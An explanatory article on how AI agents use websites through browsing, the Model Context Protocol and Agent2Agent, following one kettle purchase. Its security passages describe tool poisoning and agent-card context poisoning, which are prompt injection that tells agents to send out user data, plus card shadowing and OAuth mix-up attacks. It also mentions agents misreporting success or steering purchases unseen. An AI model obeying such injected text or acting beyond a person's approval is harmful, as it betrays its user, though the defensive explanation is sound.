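# Rebuilding the web for AI agents: protocols, site files, checkout and payments

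## What an agent needs from a website that a person does not

Since late 2024, companies and standards groups have been building ways for AI agents to use websites and online services without going through the pages that people use. An *agent* here is software that uses a language model to pursue a goal set by a person, taking steps such as searching, filling in forms or paying. It can work through a site's *human interface*, the page or app made for people to look at and click, or through a *machine interface*, which gives software named operations and structured data instead of a visual page. Several of the new machine interfaces are *protocols*, agreed message formats and rules that let programs by different makers work together. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, published in November 2024 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

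Agents can already use ordinary web pages. The need for anything else comes from how a page gets from a shop's computers to a person's eyes.

### How a page reaches a person

Suppose someone wants a kettle for under $50, delivered by Friday. The shop keeps its prices, stock and delivery dates in a database. When the person opens the shop's website, the browser requests a page and the shop's server replies with an HTML file, which is text with tags that mark headings, links, images and buttons. The browser turns the HTML into a tree of elements (the Document Object Model, or DOM) and applies style rules that set size, colour and position. It also runs scripts, small programs that may fetch more data, such as a delivery estimate for the person's address, and change the page after it has loaded. The browser displays the result on the screen. When the person fills in and submits a form, the browser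 sends the contents to the server.

Websites turn database records into visual pages that people can read easily but programs cannot. This problem is older than language models. In *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web*, Guha, Brickley and Macbeth recall that price-comparison services had to write custom software to turn HTML back into data, and that it broke every time a site changed its layout.

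A person shopping for the kettle sees a good deal that they did not ask for. They search for "kettle" and get a page of results, perhaps with adverts at the top. The results include a plastic model at $28, a steel one at $44 and one with temperature control at $62, which might tempt them to raise their budget. The page for the $44 kettle offers free delivery on Monday or express delivery on Thursday for $7. The basket page offers an extended warranty. The checkout page asks for an address and a card and shows a total of $51 before tax, including express delivery. The request left unclear whether the $50 limit covers the kettle alone or the whole order, so the person decides on the spot whether to pay the extra dollar or go back for the cheaper kettle.

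### The agent loop

An agent with the same request works in rounds, as Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* describes. The developer's application sends the model the person's request and a list of possible actions, such as click, type and scroll. The model replies with one or more actions. It has no direct connection to the browser, so the application carries them out and sends back the result, often a new screenshot. The model reads the result and replies with the next action. The rounds continue until the model answers in plain text or the application reaches its limit on rounds.

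Researchers write an agent's choice at step *t* as a policy, π(aₜ | i, oₜ, history), which means that the next action *a* depends on the instruction *i*, the current observation *o* and the record of earlier observations and actions. The observation is only a partial report of the site's state, such as a basket with one kettle and no delivery option chosen. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that works from text. At each step it receives the instruction, its last action and any error message, the page's address, and a list of the elements it can click, each with a short identifier such as "a51". The whole conversation has to fit into 26,000 tokens, the fragments of words in which language models process text. When it grows past that limit, the software replaces the oldest rounds with a short summary of facts. An agent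 that has compared a dozen kettles may reach the checkout with only a summary of the pages where it found the delivery dates.

### Three routes into a site

An agent that uses screenshots and clicks works most like a person. The application captures the visible part of the page as an image, and the model responds with a point to click, such as 512 pixels across and 742 down. The site's owner doesn't have to do anything. According to Anthropic, a screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. That is modest, but the agent needs many steps because it works through the page piece by piece and must take another screenshot to see what its last action did. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) gives the example of a button further down the page, which the agent cannot select until it has scrolled and taken another screenshot. The options in a closed drop-down menu are also missing from the image.

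The model's mistakes include giving the wrong coordinates, clicking a similar-looking neighbour and struggling with a scrollbar. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. In the kettle example, if a click just missed "express delivery", the kettle would arrive on Monday.

The second route is to give the model the page as text. The full HTML contains nearly everything, including a lot of code that only draws the page. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) notes that a page's full HTML tree can exceed a million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, a 20-step task on such pages would cost about $40, close to the price of the kettle. Those pages are extreme cases, but ordinary pages are long too.

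Many developers therefore use the *accessibility tree*, a structured version of the page that browsers produce for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. The tree keeps each element's role, name and state and leaves out most of the rest. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows the same wiki page as HTML and as an accessibility tree. A link that sits among several tags in the HTML is one line in the tree, "link 'HomePage', clickable". In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field for a weight in kilograms takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree.

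*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) measured how much input agents took in from whole pages during tasks in workplace software. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the average input per step was 56,653 tokens for HTML, 6,720 for the accessibility tree and 7,446 for the tree plus a screenshot, so the screenshot added only about 700 tokens. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, however, advises developers to read the tree first because that often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot. Both can be right, because the counts depend heavily on the page and on how much of the tree the developer requests. Anthropic suggests requesting only the elements that a user can operate. This is risky for a shopper, because a delivery date such as "arrives Monday" is usually plain text and would be left out.

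With the tree, the model acts by naming an element ("click ref_2") instead of a point. The reference survives a shift in the layout but stops working when the page changes, so the agent has to read the page again. Enomoto and colleagues sorted the actions that failed in their tests. Some named an element that did not exist, an error weaker models made more often when the input was long. Others failed because something else on the page covered the target and received the click, as a cookie notice might. The HTML used in the tests included the stacking order of elements, which probably helped stronger models avoid covered buttons, so giving the model the shortest text is not always best.

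The tree's usefulness also depends on the site's markup. *Region4Web* (2026) identifies two problems: pages whose elements lack meaningful labels, and pages that draw their content directly onto a "canvas", as many maps and games do. Anthropic also lists frames loaded from another site, which many shops use to embed a payment company's card fields. Many site owners have never labelled their pages' elements, so many agents combine the tree with screenshots. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* recommends descriptive labels on buttons, menus and forms. These help the agent in Atlas, the browser OpenAI launched in October 2025, work out what each element does, and they would also help blind visitors.

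A machine interface replaces the page with operations that the agent can call. A shop might offer one called "search_products", which takes a description, a maximum price and a latest delivery date and returns a few records, each with a name, a price and a date. A second operation might place the order. Three or four calls could then replace a search, several product pages, a basket and a checkout, and the agent would have no buttons to miss. The text is short too, although the model has to read a description of every operation on offer. The 17 operations in Anthropic's desktop tool add about 4,500 tokens to a request. The agent may still misunderstand what an operation or a value means, for example by picking the wrong operation or by entering $50 as the maximum price when the shop's figure leaves out delivery.

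The larger limit is that the agent can do only what the owner has provided for. Companies have long published application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside developers' programs call their services, but Lù and colleagues observe that these cover far fewer actions than the corresponding pages. An agent often cannot sort a list of products through an API, and a service may refuse calls from a program that makes too many. The agent then has to go back to the page. Lù and colleagues also warn about APIs that a site built for its own pages, because an agent with a powerful access key could skip the password prompt or second login step that would have stopped it on the page. Most practical designs combine APIs with browsing. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) cites a test in which agents that had both did better than agents that only browsed, and Anthropic's *Claude gets its own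 browser in Cowork* presents the browser partly as a way to reach portals that have no connector.

### Earlier layers for machines

Site owners have published material for programs before. In 1994 the webmaster Martijn Koster created robots.txt after crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically, had overwhelmed his site, as *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* recounts. The file tells crawlers which parts of a site to leave alone, but it cannot block them. Under the IETF's 2022 standard, *RFC 9309*, crawlers are only "requested to honor" its rules. *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) proposed that pages carry their meaning in a form that software agents could process. Web services, from the same period, let one company's program call another's operations over the internet. In 2011 Bing, Google and Yahoo founded schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling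 things such as products, prices and events inside ordinary pages.

These layers fared very differently. Robots.txt spread once search engines adopted it. Guha and colleagues, who write as schema.org insiders, observe that each structured data format that caught on had a widely used application that consumed it. For schema.org that was web search. Google showed labelled details next to a site's link in its results, so owners who added the labels got a better-looking entry. Within four years 31.3% of the pages in a sample of 10 billion carried the markup, up from 22% a year before, and Dublin Core's *Schema.org* puts the number of web domains using it at over 45 million in 2024. Publishing tools such as WordPress helped by adding the labels for owners. Guha and colleagues also admit to failures, all of them large vocabularies that no strong application used. The Semantic Web of 2001 had the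 same problem on a larger scale, because the agents meant to read it hardly existed. A shop deciding today whether to build an interface for agents has to guess whether agents that bring customers will use it.

### What the person sees and can stop

When an agent shops for a person, that person may no longer see the alternatives and the final total on the shop's page. Two terms describe what changes. *Visibility* is what a person can see of an agent's dealings, while they happen or afterwards. *Control* is a person's power to approve, limit, stop or undo what an agent does.

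Both already appear in the story that opens the article by Berners-Lee and colleagues. A brother and sister have their agents arrange physical therapy for their mother. The brother rejects the first plan because the hospital is across town, and sets stricter limits on place and time. The sister approves the second plan. Later that night, the brother has his agent explain how it found a clinic missing from the insurer's list.

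A person can limit an agent's actions without knowing what options it had. A firm spending cap would block the $51 order, but the person who set it might never learn that a $28 kettle was on offer. A person can also watch an agent but be unable to step in fast enough. After trying Atlas at its launch, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the main defence seemed to be for the user to watch the agent carefully at all times, which he found tedious. Even someone who watches constantly can be too late, because Claude may return several actions in one reply, and the third could be "place order". Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a person to confirm important actions to run that check before each action, not once per reply.

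Four questions bring out how any interface for agents changes the purchase:

1. Who publishes it?
2. Who uses it?
3. Does a human interface remain in the path between the request and the result?
4. What can the person see, and what can they stop?

An agent that buys a kettle by reading screenshots and clicking uses the interface the shop made for people, from the first search to the receipt. A person willing to watch the whole process can see the same adverts, delivery terms and total as any other customer, and can stop the purchase at any point before the agent presses the order button.

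## The Model Context Protocol: calling a service without its web page

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an AI application buy from a shop without using its web page. Before MCP, many companies had APIs, but AI applications had no common way to find out what a service offered and how to call it.

Without a shared protocol, developers have to write a separate connector for each pair of application and service. Ten assistants and 200 services would need up to 2,000 connectors. If they all follow one protocol, each assistant and each service needs only one implementation, or 210 in total. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, give this as the reason for MCP. The protocol fixes the format of the messages but not what the operations do. One shop may offer "search_products" and another "find_items", and the model has to work out from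 each description what the operation returns.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The *host* is the AI application a person uses, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop. A *server* is a program that offers a service's functions through the protocol, not the machine it runs on. A *client* is the part of the host that handles the connection to one server, so a host connected to a shop and a calendar runs two clients.

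Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts. A *tool* is a named operation with a description and typed inputs, such as a product search. A *resource* is data for the host to read, such as the shop's returns policy. A *prompt* is a reusable template, such as a request to compare two products. Tools matter most for buying a kettle, because the model can choose and call them without further instructions from the person.

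According to *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026), MCP's designers first intended it for programs that exchange text on the same computer. A server that reads files on a laptop can still work this way. A shop would run a remote server, which clients reach over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. In both cases the messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a standard format for writing requests and replies as labelled values in plain text.

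### A kettle search in three messages

The messages below are invented but follow the format in the *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026). They leave out the metadata that every real request carries.

The client starts with a request called "tools/list". The shop's server replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
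      "name": "search_products",
      "title": "Product search",
      "description": "Search the shop. Prices are in US dollars without delivery.",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "query": {"type": "string"},
          "max_price": {"type": "number"},
          "deliver_by": {"type": "string"}
        },
        "required": ["query"]
      }
    }],
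    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

The "id" lets the client match a reply to its request, and "resultType" marks the reply as finished. The tool's "name" must be unique only within this server, so a host connected to two shops may need to add a prefix to tell their search tools apart. The "title" is an optional display name. The "description" explains the tool to the model, including, here, that delivery costs extra. The "inputSchema" lists the inputs and their types, and only the search term is required. The last two fields let the client keep the list for 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes) and share it between users.

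The host adds this list to the model's input along with the person's request. The model then picks a tool and writes the arguments, a sequence that Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, describe as the typical workflow. The client sends the call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
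  "params": {
    "name": "search_products",
    "arguments": {
      "query": "kettle",
      "max_price": 50,
      "deliver_by": "2026-10-09"
    }
  }
}
```

The "method" is the kind of request, and "params" holds the tool's name and the values for this search. The model has turned "Friday" into a date and "under $50" into a maximum price for the kettle alone. The server answers:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
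  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "structuredContent": {
      "products": [
        {"sku": "K28", "name": "Plastic kettle", "price": 28,
         "delivery_cost": 7, "arrives": "2026-10-08"},
        {"sku": "K44", "name": "Steel kettle", "price": 44,
         "delivery_cost": 7, "arrives": "2026-10-08"}
      ]
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The products are in "structuredContent", each with a stock code ("sku"). The specification recommends that the server also send the data as plain text, for older clients. If the model had asked for delivery on a date in the past, "isError" would be true and the server could explain the problem, so the model could correct the date and try again. A call to a tool that doesn't exist produces a different kind of error, which models are less likely to recover from.

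The agent now has two prices and two delivery dates, which it got without scrolling or clicking and hasn't yet shown to the person. The search excluded the $62 kettle, and the results contain no adverts unless the shop adds them to the data.

### What the person sees of a call

The host determines what appears on the person's screen. The specification states that "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model", but it advises that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. The host should show which tools the model has, show when one runs and ask for confirmation. The client should show the person a call's inputs before sending them. The Model Context Protocol site adds that the client should log tool use.

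All of this is worded as "SHOULD", which in technical standards marks a recommendation that implementers can depart from if they have a reason, while "MUST" marks a requirement. The maker of a host is therefore not bound by any of it. The first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), already had the same wording about a human in the loop. The shop can't check whether anyone approved the call above, because the call has no field that records approval.

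Majeed and colleagues collected 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP servers, had a language model classify the code, and checked samples by hand. In 37.2% of the applications, the user must approve a tool call before it runs. In the other 62.8%, the model can run any enabled tool without approval. ChatMCP, for example, opens a dialog that the user must answer before the call goes ahead, while NextChat sends the request straight to the server and only logs it.

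Most of the applications (77.2%) let the user choose in advance which servers or tools are available. A user could keep an agent away from a shop's ordering tool this way, but once the tool is on, the setting doesn't limit individual orders. A fifth of the applications have neither this control nor an approval step. These percentages are of applications, not users, and the sample leaves out closed products such as ChatGPT. Some of the applications are tools for developers, who may have less need to approve each call.

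Even with an approval step, a person may not see the tool descriptions that the model reads, because the specification doesn't call for the host to show them. Someone could approve a search for a kettle under $50 without knowing that the tool's description also contained an instruction to recommend the shop's own brand first, a pitch that the shop would have to make in view of the customer on a web page.

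A hostile server could use the description to do more harm, for example by telling the agent to send the server the person's data. Sohail calls this tool poisoning. It is a form of *prompt injection*, which means placing text where an agent will read it to make the agent follow someone other than its user. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations (optional labels describing its behaviour) unless they come from a trusted server, but the host or its user must still decide which servers to trust.

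### The revision of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the project released the largest revision of MCP since its launch. The main changes concern remote servers, which had been awkward to run at scale.

Under the previous version, a client opened with an "initialize" request that gave its protocol version and the features it supported. The server could reply with a session identifier, which the client then had to attach to every later request. A large shop runs many copies of its server program behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. Only the copy that opened a session had a record of it, so the shop had to route each client back to that copy or keep all sessions in a shared store. GitHub, the code-hosting company, used a shared store, and Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that this required a database write for every new session and a database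 read for every request.

The new version drops both the opening exchange and the session. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), each request instead carries the protocol version and the client's supported features, and should also carry the client's name. A client can first send a "server/discover" request to ask about the server's features, but it doesn't have to. The HTTP headers of a remote request contain the method and the tool's name, here "tools/call" and "search_products", so a load balancer or rate limiter can read them without examining the rest of the message.

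In this *stateless* design, any copy of the server can answer any request because it doesn't need a record of earlier exchanges. Ordinary web services already work this way, so a shop can run an MCP server on the same equipment as the rest of its site. The revision let GitHub remove its session database and stop inspecting the body of every request. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, benefits from favorable reports about the protocol, but GitHub's changes are specific enough to show what the revision saves.

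#### Baskets and questions

A shop still needs to keep track of a purchase from one step to the next. It can offer a tool that creates a basket and returns an identifier such as "bsk_a1b2c3". The model then includes the identifier whenever it adds a kettle or chooses a delivery option. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, argues that this is better than a hidden session because the model can reason about the identifier, which can also appear in the logs. She also warns that the risk merely moves from the session to the identifier if anyone who holds it can do anything with the basket. The specification accordingly advises shops with logins to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket.

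The design also relies on the model to keep track of details such as the basket's identifier. An agent whose software replaces old steps with a summary, like the text-based agent in the previous section, could lose that identifier along with the delivery dates. If a reply breaks off, the client has to send the request again under a new number. Repeating a search does no harm, but if the request was for a purchase, the shop needs its own safeguard against filling the order twice.

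A server sometimes needs an answer from the person partway through a call. Before the revision, it had to hold a connection open while it waited. Now it replies with "input_required" and a question, such as whether to go ahead at $51 including express delivery. The host asks the person, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate adds that a server may ask only while it is handling a request.

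This lets the shop show a person the total. Supabase, a database company, couldn't ask users questions this way before because its server kept no sessions. It now wants to ask them to confirm a query that would delete data or the cost of a new project. The shop still decides whether to ask, and it gets the answer only through the host.

#### Logging in

A product search may be open to anyone, but placing an order usually requires an account. MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The person logs in with the shop's authorization server, which gives the host a short-lived code. The host exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to later requests.

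One host may deal with many authorization servers, so a malicious server can trick it into sending over a code that an honest one issued. This is called a *mix-up attack*. Under the new rules, a client must check the issuer's name when a response includes it, and must not reuse one issuer's credentials with another. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, overstates the check's current effect by writing that it closes an entire class of these attacks. The rules only recommend that authorization servers send the name, and clients can't check it when it is missing. The project expects a future version to have clients reject responses without the name.

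The revision also changes how a host identifies itself to authorization servers. Until now, many hosts registered separately with each server. The preferred method is now for the host's maker to publish a description of the application at a web address, where any authorization server can read it. The access token shows that the host may act in the person's account, but nothing in this process records what the person agreed to buy, such as a $44 kettle with $7 delivery.

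#### Who can change the protocol

The revision broke compatibility with older software in several places, which is a problem for a shop that has just built a server. A new deprecation policy guarantees at least twelve months between the decision to retire a feature and its earliest removal. The first features deprecated under it include three from the core protocol: "roots", which told a server which folders to work in; "sampling", which let a server use the host's language model; and "logging", which carried a server's log messages. Jones welcomes the narrower protocol but sees a drawback in losing sampling, because developers whose servers need a model now have to arrange one with a provider, which could make it harder to switch providers.

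Anthropic gave up sole ownership of the process on 9 December 2025, when it donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) names David Soria Parra, one of MCP's inventors, and Den Delimarsky as lead maintainers. McCaffrey, who works at Microsoft, is a core maintainer.

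Changes to the standard now also need a matching test in a shared test suite before they become final. Jones, a vice president at the foundation, argues that without such tests a standard can turn into whatever the largest implementation does. The foundation controls the text of the specification, but an assistant's maker still decides whether the assistant asks before it buys.

### MCP Apps: an interface inside the chat

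A list of product records suits a model, but a person choosing a kettle may want to see the colour, compare sizes and pick a delivery slot. *MCP Apps*, launched on 26 January 2026 and now an official extension of the protocol, lets a server send an interface that the host shows inside the conversation. A shop could answer the kettle search with a row of photographs, prices and buttons.

The interface is HTML, which the host displays in a sandboxed frame that the browser isolates from the rest of the application. Servers declare their templates in advance so that a host can inspect them before anything runs. When the person presses a button, the frame sends an MCP message to the host, and the request goes through the same checks as a call from the model, including any consent steps the host has.

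Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) presents the benefit as letting users see what a connector (Anthropic's name for an MCP server added to Claude) is doing and work with it without leaving the chat. MCP let agents use services without web pages, but it can now send small pages back, evidently because text alone was not enough for some of the choices that people want to make themselves.

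The shop regains some influence too. It designs the frame, so it can put the $62 kettle first or offer the extended warranty again. But unlike on its own website, the shop depends on the host, which has to support the extension and decides how the frame appears in the chat. WebMCP, a proposed browser feature, instead adds tools to a page that the person already has open.

### What the adoption figures count

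Anthropic reported in July 2026 that MCP had passed 400 million SDK downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. An SDK (software development kit) is a library that saves developers from writing the protocol's messages themselves. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, published the same day, put the figure for the main SDKs at close to half a billion. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 97 million a month within MCP's first year.

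A download is counted each time a computer fetches the library. Automated systems often fetch it again when developers test or update their software, so one busy team can account for thousands of downloads. But an assistant built from a single download may serve millions of people, and 18.9% of the applications that Majeed and colleagues examined don't use an official SDK. The totals are good evidence that developers are doing far more with MCP than a year ago, but they don't measure how many people use it or how many websites an agent can reach through it.

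Anthropic also reports a figure closer to actual use, saying that millions of people a day use the MCP servers in Claude's directory, which lists over 950. It gives no breakdown by server, so a few popular connectors for email or documents could account for most of that use. In the same announcement, Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, says agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. These agents use the service without its web pages, but Honeycomb's customers are mostly engineers.

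#### How many servers there are

Public catalogues have far more listings than Claude's directory, largely because they list the same servers repeatedly. Tang and colleagues gathered 414,733 listings from 17 marketplaces. After they removed entries without usable code and merged duplicates, 124,267 separate projects remained, fewer than a third of the listings. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) had earlier found the same problem on MCP Market, where only 3,765 of the 14,280 listed servers passed validation.

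The 124,267 projects don't all offer different services. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools from different servers that all send an email through Gmail. They identified the tools from published source code, so their count includes servers that nobody runs and leaves out servers whose owners keep the code private, as a retailer might.

The simplest test of a server is whether it starts. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) tried this with 7,222 open-source servers meant to run on the user's own computer. It found that 86.3% of the Python servers started, as did 72.7% of those written for Node, the usual system for running JavaScript outside a browser. The rate was much lower in other languages, down to 11.9% for Rust. This test doesn't show whether a server can do its task, and some servers may have failed to start only because the test didn't supply a setting they needed.

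Remote servers, the kind a shop would run, did worse in Sohail's test. He tried 179, and 76 accepted a connection. He connected to 20 of the 29 he tried from the project's own registry and 56 of the 150 from Smithery, a commercial platform where he deliberately included little-used servers. The sample is small, and Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, before most of MCP's growth.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) gives a newer estimate of at least 21,000 MCP addresses on the open internet in May 2026. It also reports that of 464 servers that responded in one round of tests, 193 were unreachable about three days later, so a shopping agent couldn't rely on an old list of servers like these.

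#### What they connect to

MCP has spread well beyond programming. Tang and colleagues extracted 1.33 million tools from the published code and assigned 85% of them to fields other than software development, including finance, media and healthcare. Shopping is harder to find. Chidambaram and colleagues sorted the descriptions of 28,325 GitHub projects involving MCP into 15 topics, none of which was retail. The nearest was travel booking, with 330 projects, though some shopping projects may be among the 28.6% that fitted no topic. Another 416 projects involved browsers, and their descriptions often mention tabs and page elements, so some developers seem to be using MCP to build new ways of operating ordinary web pages.

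Servers that companies publish themselves are the best guide to whether services are opening up to agents. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri et al., 2025) examined 116 of these official servers. According to Chidambaram and colleagues' summary of the study, 89% of the servers relied wholly or partly on an API the company already had, and 92% of the tools did little more than pass a call on to it. The median server exposed only 19% of the API's operations.

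For most of these companies, MCP has made an existing API easier for agents to use, but the MCP server often covers only a small part of that API, which already offered fewer functions than the website. An agent that finds the $44 kettle through a shop's official server may still have to open the shop's website to change the delivery date.

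## The Agent2Agent protocol: agents that delegate work to other agents

A personal agent that uses a shop's MCP server still has to search, compare the records and decide which tool to call next. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets the personal agent hand the whole job to the shop's own agent. The personal agent sends a request, often in ordinary language, and the shop's agent decides how to carry it out.

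A shop can use both A2A and MCP. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives the example of a retail store whose inventory agent uses MCP to access the store's data. A personal agent could reach that inventory agent through A2A without knowing which tools it calls.

Unlike the MCP search in the previous section, A2A has no field for the maximum price, so the shop's agent has to work out what "under $50" covers. But the personal agent can ask for things that no tool has a field for, such as a quiet kettle that fits under a low shelf.

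### Cards, tasks and artifacts

An agent that accepts work publishes an *Agent Card*, a file that describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), other agents first look for a file called agent-card.json in a fixed folder of the website. The personal agent therefore has to know the shop's web address to find the card. A2A has no standard directory, so someone has to compile a list of shops, and a shop missing from that list may never get the request.

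This abridged card is invented but uses the fields of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*:

```json
{
  "name": "Shop assistant",
  "description": "Finds and orders kitchen appliances.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "(address of the shop's agent)",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false},
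  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "buy_appliance",
    "name": "Buy an appliance",
    "description": "Recommends a product and places the order.",
    "tags": ["kitchen", "shopping"],
    "examples": ["Find me a toaster that arrives tomorrow"]
  }]
}
```

The "supportedInterfaces" field lists addresses and message formats in the shop's order of preference. The "skills" field replaces MCP's list of tools, but a skill has no typed list of inputs. The personal agent's model has to judge from its description and examples whether the shop can help, unless a developer has written rules for that choice. Each skill can have its own login requirements, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out, so a shop could answer questions from anyone and take orders only from account holders.

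The personal agent starts by sending a *message*, which can contain text, files or structured data. The shop's agent can reply directly to a simple question. For longer work, it creates a *task*, a unit of work with an identifier and a state. The result of a task is an *artifact*, such as a document or an order confirmation.

A task in progress is either "submitted" or "working". It ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected", and after that it accepts no further messages. It is interrupted as "input required" when the shop's agent needs more information, or as "auth required" when the agent needs a credential or an approval. A ninth value is for tasks whose state is unknown.

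Suppose the personal agent asks the shop's agent to buy a kettle for under $50, delivered by Friday. The reply might be:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-7",
    "contextId": "ctx-3",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "parts": [{
          "text": "Our steel kettle costs $44. With delivery by Friday the total is $51. Shall I order it?"
        }]
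      }
    }
  }
}
```

The personal agent answers with a new message that includes the identifier "task-7". If the answer is yes, the shop's agent places the order and returns the finished task:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-7",
    "contextId": "ctx-3",
    "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
    "artifacts": [{
      "artifactId": "art-1",
      "name": "Order confirmation",
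      "parts": [{
        "data": {"sku": "K44", "total": 51, "arrives": "2026-10-08"}
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

By default, an agent responds to a request only when the task ends or it needs something from the caller. If the shop has to order the kettle from a supplier first, the personal agent can check back from time to time or keep a connection open for updates. Some agents can also send updates to an address that the caller registers, but this shop's agent doesn't support that, according to its card.

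### Where a person could be asked

The person could choose the shop, but A2A doesn't require them to. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) presents agents finding each other and delegating tasks "without a human brokering the handoff" as a benefit.

The personal agent can answer the question about the $51 total without asking the person, though this is the obvious moment to involve them. The specification describes "input required" as a need for more *user* input, but the question goes to the personal agent. Each message also has the role "user" or "agent", but "user" only means that it came from the calling side. The shop therefore sees the same label whether the person agreed to the extra dollar or the personal agent decided that it didn't matter.

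The shop's agent might take "under $50" to mean the price of the kettle alone. It could then go straight from "working" to "completed" without asking, and report a $51 order.

The "auth required" state has stricter rules. The shop's agent might use it to request permission to charge the person's account. According to Ghumare, the personal agent can answer, negotiate or refuse, or pass the request up the chain if it is itself working for another agent. Entering the state doesn't authorise anything, and the shop's agent must not assume that a credential it receives covers later messages in the same task. These rules stop an agent from using one permission for several actions, but they still allow software to give the permission if the person has set it up to do so. A2A leaves payment itself to other protocols, some of which keep a signed record of the person's consent.

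Stopping a purchase is less certain than approving one. The personal agent can ask to cancel the task, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* doesn't guarantee that the request will succeed. Once the task is completed, it can't be cancelled, and the person depends on the shop's returns policy.

The record may also have gaps, because the shop's agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history. Someone who looks up the order later might find the confirmation but not the question that came before it. A careful personal agent would keep its own copy of the exchange.

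### Why the other agent stays opaque

One of A2A's guiding principles is "opaque execution", which means agents work together using their cards and messages, without having to reveal their plans, memory or tools.

This protects a shop's trade secrets. The shop's agent might have information on what the shop paid for each kettle, which models it wants to clear and how large a discount the agent may offer. It also protects the customer, whose personal agent doesn't have to reveal the most they would pay. The kettle request revealed that limit by mentioning $50, so a shop's agent could set its offer just below that figure.

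The other argument is that developers build agents with different frameworks, so a protocol that exposed their internal workings would have to define one format for all of them. With A2A, a shop can replace its model or rewrite its software without breaking the connection, as long as its agent still handles the same messages.

The drawback is that neither the person nor the personal agent can inspect how the shop's agent made its choice. In the MCP example, the personal agent received records for both the $28 and the $44 kettle, but here it received only one recommendation. The shop's agent may have left out the plastic kettle because steel lasts longer, or because the shop earns more on steel. The personal agent can ask for a reason, but it can't check whether the answer is true.

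An MCP server can also hide products, since the caller can't see the code behind a search tool. But the personal agent can repeat a search with a different maximum price and compare the results. Testing is harder with an agent that interprets each request afresh and may answer the same question differently the next day.

The shop's agent can also delegate part of the work, for example to a courier's agent, while the personal agent still sees only "task-7". The Agentic AI Foundation calls A2A exchanges "observable", which is true of the messages and states that pass between two agents. But Ghumare reports that developers complain that a request can pass through an A2A agent and then several MCP servers, each monitored separately.

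### What a signed card proves

A personal agent downloads the card and may put its text into the model's input. Ghumare describes two attacks identified by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In *shadowing*, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so the kettle order goes to the attacker. In *context poisoning*, the card's descriptions or example requests contain instructions meant for the calling model, much like tool poisoning in MCP.

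Version 1.0 of A2A specifies exactly how to sign cards. The shop first formats the card by fixed rules for spacing and field order, so that two cards with the same content are identical character for character. It then uses a private key to compute a signature from that text. The personal agent formats its copy by the same rules and checks the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker has changed the address, the check fails.

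A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key signed this exact card. If the personal agent already has a record of the shop's key, it can confirm that the card is the shop's. Otherwise the signature doesn't identify the signer, since an attacker can create a key and validly sign a card full of hidden instructions. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the shop's agent does what its card claims or that it will recommend the better kettle.

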